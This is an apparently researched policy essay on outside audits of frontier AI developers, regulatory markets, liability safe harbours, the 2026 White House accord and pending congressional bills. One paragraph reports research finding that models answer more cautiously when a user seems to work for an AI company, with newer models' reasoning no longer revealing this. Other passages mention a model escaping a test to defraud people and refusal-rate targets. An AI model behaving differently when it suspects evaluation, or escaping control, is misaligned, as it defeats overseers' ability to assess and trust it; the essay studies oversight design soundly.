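| What can follow a bad report | Fines or closure by the regulator | Fines or closure by the regulator | Public criticism |

### Who counts as an auditor

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also does not define an assessor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

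The first appointments show how much the terms can vary. Anthropic has given METR continuing access, while OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he considers the claim plausible.

Appointments by the other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are harder to find, though the deadline is still some weeks away. Google and Meta have experience of outside assessment. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

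Desai would require minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. She is particularly worried about firms that assess controls they helped to design. This concern could apply to a large consultancy such as Accenture, which also helps clients adopt AI.

She also warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for a general endorsement. METR's October review, for example, covered only the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. In another section, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' chats with its models. The Next Web considered this the most serious thing in the document. Someone who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low might assume that METR had judged those filters too.

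Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects the public, as well as careful auditors whose competitors do the work badly for less. The Gujarat case supports this, since the going price there did not cover an honest set of measurements.

Desai and Sullivan both have a financial interest in the outcome. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, and strict formal qualifications would favour established audit firms over research groups such as METR. Desai accepts, however, that an assessment needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, and that neither can judge everything. Desai's and Sullivan's proposals would leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor. This was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat, where auditors already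 had formal qualifications and a certificate from the regulator.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital-rights non-profit CDT, argues that a useful assessment must examine the most consequential sources of risk, cover the harms that affect people most, and avoid protecting AI companies more than the public. Its example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A fully independent auditor would not have solved that problem, because the law set the audit's scope.

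### Applying the Gujarat design to six developers

Suppose the six signatories set up a common fund under a board that none of them controls. Each developer has two full audits a year at $5 million each, so the 12 audits cost $60 million. A second team repeats a fifth of the work in every audit, which adds $12 million. If the developers split the $72 million equally, each pays $12 million a year. Large developers could pay more and small ones less, as long as the amount never depends on what the auditors find.

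For each audit, the board takes its list of qualified teams, removes any with a conflict of interest, and draws one of the rest at random. If six teams remain, the developer's favourite has a one-in-six chance of getting the job. A team gains nothing by being lenient, because it has the same chance in the next draw as a strict one.

Repeating part of every audit works better here than repeating a few audits in full. If the second team redid one complete audit in five, an auditor with two audits a year would have a 64 per cent chance of not being checked that year. In Gujarat each audit produced many separate readings, so the engineers needed only a sample to learn a lot about each auditor.

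The design fits AI badly in several ways, starting with the supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Chiodo thinks an AI audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people can earn far more as developers. METR already appears on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists. If only two or three teams can do the work, assigning them by lottery changes little, although a fund that paid well and reliably might lead more teams to form.

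Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for factories. A developer that chooses its evaluators can pick people it trusts with an unreleased model. Under a lottery, it might have to admit a team that had worked at a rival a few months earlier, and a second team sent to repeat the checks would double the number of outsiders who know its secrets. The board could require a waiting period between competing clients, but there are so few teams that this would leave some of them idle. Repeat checks could at least take place on the developer's premises, so that nothing confidential left the building.

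Repeated measurement is the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who test the same waste pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams of AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability, because no agreed test settles the question. Paying them for accuracy would mean paying the first team to guess what the second will conclude. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

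The fund could limit accuracy pay to the parts of an audit that a second team can repeat, such as measuring how often a model answers a fixed set of pathogen questions, or checking whether the company's records show that it ran a required test. For the other parts, it could adapt a proposal by the economist David Rahman, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. The board could secretly have someone add a flaw to a test copy of a model, or a gap to a set of monitoring logs, and pay a bonus to auditors who find it. It should replace auditors who miss these planted flaws, though auditors who find them might still miss natural ones.

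A factory can also pollute less on the day of a visit, for example by running its boilers less, so the engineers in Gujarat came unannounced. AI models can adapt similarly. Researchers at Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company, Krywko reports. The effect was small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows it. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen.

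Even accurate audits might change little without a regulator to act on them. Duflo and colleagues matched 8,627 inspections in Gujarat to 4,269 official actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. A plant therefore had good reason to clean up once the regulator could trust its audit, and it risked closure if it failed to submit one. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer that drew a strict team could leave the fund.

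## Government backing for private standards

A developer can leave any scheme it joined voluntarily, whether an audit fund, an association or a certification programme. Governments can make leaving expensive or illegal, and can apply private rules to companies that never joined. Four ways of doing this are in use or under discussion for AI, and they have quite different effects on the two kinds of free-riding.

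| Form of backing | Copying without paying | Benefiting without complying |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must buy private oversight | Every developer pays a regulator, but regulators can copy each other | No developer may operate without a regulator |
| Certified developers get legal protection | Uncertified developers can still copy the rules | Uncertified developers face more lawsuits |
| Courts use private standards as evidence of reasonable care | The author gets nothing | Developers that ignore an accepted standard may lose in court |
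| Government brokers a pledge | The author gets nothing | Developers risk only criticism |

### Compulsory purchase

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the buyers. Their main worked example is a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon:

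1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. It sets the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to produce certain toxins.
3. A group of experts decides which testing companies can deliver that outcome, and licenses them.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays its fee and accepts its requirements. The government can also authorise the testing company to collect fines.
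5. The experts keep checking the results, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The scheme is meant to fix two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and private standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI with the steam boilers that used to explode on American riverboats. The Franklin Institute, a private body, could write a boiler standard in 1836 because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree much more about what counts as a fair hiring system. The pathogen test is more like the boiler standard, so the argument for democratic authority is weaker there, although somebody must still decide how many legitimate biology questions a model may refuse for the sake of safety.

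Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. These numerical targets are easy to check, but a model can meet them and still help a person who words a dangerous request differently from the test questions. In a regulatory market, the government would specify how much misuse it will tolerate, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of measuring misuse.

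Compulsory purchase would prevent Cedar, the developer that skipped the pathogen test, from operating without a regulator. It is less effective against copying. Suppose five regulators each have two of the ten developers as clients, and one regulator spends $2.4 million on a new test. It must recover $1.2 million from each client. If it publishes the test, a rival regulator can use it without paying to develop it and offer both clients a lower fee.

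Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to invest in written rules and also in technology, such as software that searches a model for weaknesses. Technology is harder to copy than text, especially if the regulator keeps it secret. The licensing experts could still examine a secret test in confidence.

Under this scheme, a poorer country could license a regulator that richer countries have already examined. Hadfield and Clark call this free-riding, but they welcome it. The poorer country would get cheap oversight and could still withdraw the licence later. A developer could also use one regulator in several countries, even if each country set its own targets.

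The small number of developers is a more serious difficulty. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. They also suggest that a government could supervise five or ten regulators much more easily than 1,000 AI companies. But with only ten frontier developers, supervising five regulators might be no easier than supervising the developers directly.

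### Legal protection in return for certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the idea of licensed private regulators but lets developers choose whether to join. A government commission would license the private bodies, which would publish standards and audit each certified developer once a year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or damage) when a customer misuses its model.

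A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. It would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company for it, and Ball thinks regulation deals with such misuse better than lawsuits do. He adds that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most tort cases also end in dismissal or settlement, so they give other companies no precedent to follow.

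The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company cannot easily stop a particular fraudulent sentence, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and monitor others. A victim therefore has more reason to ask why the developer's safeguards failed.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it expects to pay in lawsuits. Suppose it expects to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims, and certification would protect it from those claims but cost $12 million a year, including the extra safety work. Joining would save it $18 million a year. If only a third of the victims could trace their injuries to its model, it would expect to pay $10 million, and joining would cost it $2 million more than it saved. The incentive to join is therefore weakest for untraceable harms. When a developer joins, its victims lose compensation, so the public gains only if the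 certified safeguards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the general approach but objects to its dependence on developers' fear of the liability system. If developers join mainly to escape a bad liability system, legislators who want them to join have a reason not to improve it. Makers of other new technologies would then have to put up with that system too.

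California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general approve the private bodies, and would have given developers certified by those bodies a defence against claims for injury and property damage. It did not pass in 2025, and any bill still pending when the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, 2026 must be reintroduced.

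Later proposals call the private body an independent verification organization (IVO). Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes a bill introduced in Ohio that would give a developer that submits to an IVO's checks a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

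A rebuttable presumption is weaker than Ball's safe harbour, so it leaves victims better off but gives developers less reason to join. Ball suggests the presumption as a possible compromise. He also suggests the option of keeping the full safe harbour only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still be exposed to lawsuits over the largest disasters, although few could pay for the damage.

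Hadfield and Freedman expect other rewards to help. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments and large companies could buy only from those developers. Cedar could still choose not to join, but it would miss out on some business.

### Choosing the most lenient regulator

In both schemes, the developer picks its own regulator, much as factories in Gujarat picked their own auditors. A strict regulator may therefore lose clients to a lenient one.

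Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence. Officials would check the results themselves. In banking, for example, they could inspect random samples of transactions to see how much money laundering a regulator's clients had missed. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated to win business.

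Outcome targets work well when failures are common enough to count, as with self-driving car accidents, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would have a 90 per cent chance of a perfect record, and the strict one 98 per cent. The government could not tell them apart by their results. It would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which requires the technical skill it was hoping they would provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to recruit more experts.

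They also give two examples of governments that failed to supervise private checkers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American law protected credit rating agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no public body formally oversaw them. The federal aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise this properly before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Both examples suggest that the power to withdraw a licence is of little use unless the government also funds supervision.

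Ball adds a penalty for the developers. If the commission revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lenient body, because another client's disaster could leave it exposed to lawsuits. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt and would keep it for serious misconduct.

He does not specify whether developers would also lose protection for harms that had already happened. If they lost it only for future harms, they could move to another body and regain it fairly quickly. If they lost it for past harms too, the threat would be much stronger, but a developer might have to pay for failures it could not have seen. Officials might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified most of the industry.

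### A model of regulatory markets

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to examine how governments should pay private regulators. In this kind of model, companies and regulators try different strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating the best strategy in advance.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. A careful regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none but saves one unit of cost. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a careful regulator. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster, and those that are caught must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

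Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' profits are as follows.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
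|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the last row. A careful regulator deters these companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It does better by becoming careless, and the companies then become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would still have nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units and loses them only if it becomes careless. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

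In the simulations, almost no regulators remained careful under the bounty. Many did under the vigilant incentive, in conditions where society wanted companies to be safe but the companies preferred to take risks. Some regulators still became careless, because once companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by not checking.

The result supports paying for oversight even when it finds nothing wrong. But the model assumes that the government learns about every failure the regulator missed. If it learned of only half, a careless regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 units to make care worthwhile. If it learned of only one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 units.

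The model also captures little of how companies might shop for a lenient regulator, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues do expect companies to pay more for favourable treatment, which is one reason they assume careful regulators earn less. They also acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead more than the imitators in the model do.

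They then compared the market with a government that regulated companies directly and was equally good at catching them. The government reduced risk more, but it slowed companies down in cases where society would have preferred speed. Private regulators caused less of this unwanted delay because they stopped investing when careful checks no longer paid. The market therefore did better overall across a wide range of possible risks.

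This advantage matters less for the most dangerous models. Bova and colleagues found that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. The government's greater success at reducing risk then matters more, provided it can match the private regulators' skill.

### Acting too late, and keeping secrets

Leicht doubts that the threat of later lawsuits would restrain a company that believed it was about to release a world-changing system. Such a company might expect the courts to matter much less afterwards, and would leave Ball's voluntary scheme. This situation may be unlikely, but Leicht thinks many of the worst outcomes begin with it. Compulsory purchase would remove the option of leaving. Someone would still need the power to stop the release, and Leicht thinks a government could acquire that power more easily than a private body.

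To use it well, officials would have to recognise a dangerous model, which they would learn to do by examining ordinary ones. If private bodies examined all the ordinary models, officials might never learn. Leicht would therefore accept some duplication of work but worries that legislators would not pay for it.

National security concerns could also lead a government to exempt its most important developers from private oversight, either because inspections slow them down or because it does not trust outsiders with their secrets. The strictest rules would then apply to everyone except the developers with the most powerful models. Alternatively, the government might require private regulators to maintain expensive security. Leicht prefers this but points out that it would keep new regulators out of the market. If security cost $20 million a year, a regulator with two clients would have to charge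 each of them another $10 million.

### Private standards in court

Courts can apply a private standard to a developer that never bought it, joined the association that wrote it or applied for a certificate. In a negligence case, an accepted standard is evidence of what careful companies do.

The man who ended up in hospital after following a pharmacy chatbot's advice could use a published standard in a lawsuit against the vendor. If the standard recommended a 500-question test for every new version, an expert witness could tell the jury that careful vendors run this test. The vendor could not defend itself merely by saying that it had never agreed to the standard. The man would still have to prove that skipping the test caused his injury.

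A company that follows common practice can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Although few tug companies supplied radios, a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore cannot fully protect themselves from liability by agreeing on a weak test.

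If a legislature adopts a private standard, victims can prove negligence more easily, because in many American states breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. Adoption may also reduce the publisher's control over the standard's text to some extent, as the disputes over building codes showed.

This form of backing puts pressure on Cedar but does not pay Alder, which wrote the pathogen test. It may also make standards more expensive to write by exposing their writers to liability. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man had caught HIV from a transfusion. New Jersey's highest court held that the association, whose standards blood banks followed, owed him a duty of care and could be liable for failing to recommend a screening test. A California appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association in 1999. A small non-profit that writes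 AI tests might want insurance, or legal immunity for honest mistakes, before taking that risk.

Ball objects to relying on courts because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first rules, and the cases that happened to arise would determine what those rules covered. A good private standard reduces this problem by giving the court something better than guesswork to rely on, but the court would still apply it only after an injury.

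### The White House accord

The weakest form of backing is the one that American developers actually have. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

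- Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

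The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. According to Stan, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which might eventually add some outside pressure.

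The larger weakness is that the January deadline concerns each company's own internal standards. A developer could keep all four commitments by setting itself an easy standard, hiring an auditor to confirm that it meets that standard, and reporting the result to its board.

The dates could still give the companies some of the assurance that Alder and Birch needed before holding back. In January, everyone will see whether the six companies have named their auditors, and a company that has not will find it harder to claim that it is cooperating. Naming an auditor is only modest evidence that a company will show restraint, since hiring one costs much less than delaying a model.

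The accord also does little about either kind of free-riding beyond the six signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they publish the results, other companies can copy them for free, and the accord has no arrangement for sharing the cost. Because the accord is not a statute, it does not exempt the signatories from antitrust law if they agree to punish a company that ignores their standards.

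### What only government can supply

According to Hadfield and Freedman, only a government can make a democratic choice about which risks a society will accept, set minimum rules for every company, decide who is liable for harm, and license or disqualify the people doing the checking. A president signed the accord, but it contains no general minimum rules, liability rules or licensing. It does say that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

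The historical evidence on whether private standards need government backing is mixed. American railways agreed on standard times and track gauges largely by themselves, as companies often do with standards that let their systems connect. Stockbrokers have a private regulator, but a federal agency supervises it. Both cases fit the argument that private rules need more public support when compliance mainly protects other people.

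The third example, ICANN, fits less well. Hadfield and Freedman describe it as managing internet names under delegation from the US government, but its contract with the government ended in 2016 and it has continued without one. ICANN also has an unusual advantage because companies need its approval to sell addresses under the main internet endings, whereas AI developers need no private body's permission to release a model.

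Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulatory market cannot make an unwilling government regulate. Officials who fear falling behind China may tolerate a lenient regulator just as they might decline to write strict rules themselves.

### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals in Congress would give the federal government a much larger role than the accord does. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still reward developers for private verification.

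The proposals differ in how much room they would leave for private standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers and private bodies would probably keep writing much of the detail. The regulator could still step in if a model looked dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The regulator could then require the pathogen test, which Cedar can ignore under the accord. Private evaluators could still supply evidence, but a public official would decide whether it was good enough.

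The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would do some of the work that METR now does at Anthropic, but a developer could not ask them to leave. Taxpayers could also fund tests that no private author can afford to give away. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This is nearly the opposite of Ball's exchange, although Ball too would leave developers liable when a model escapes and causes harm on its own.

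None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would not have applied until June 2028.
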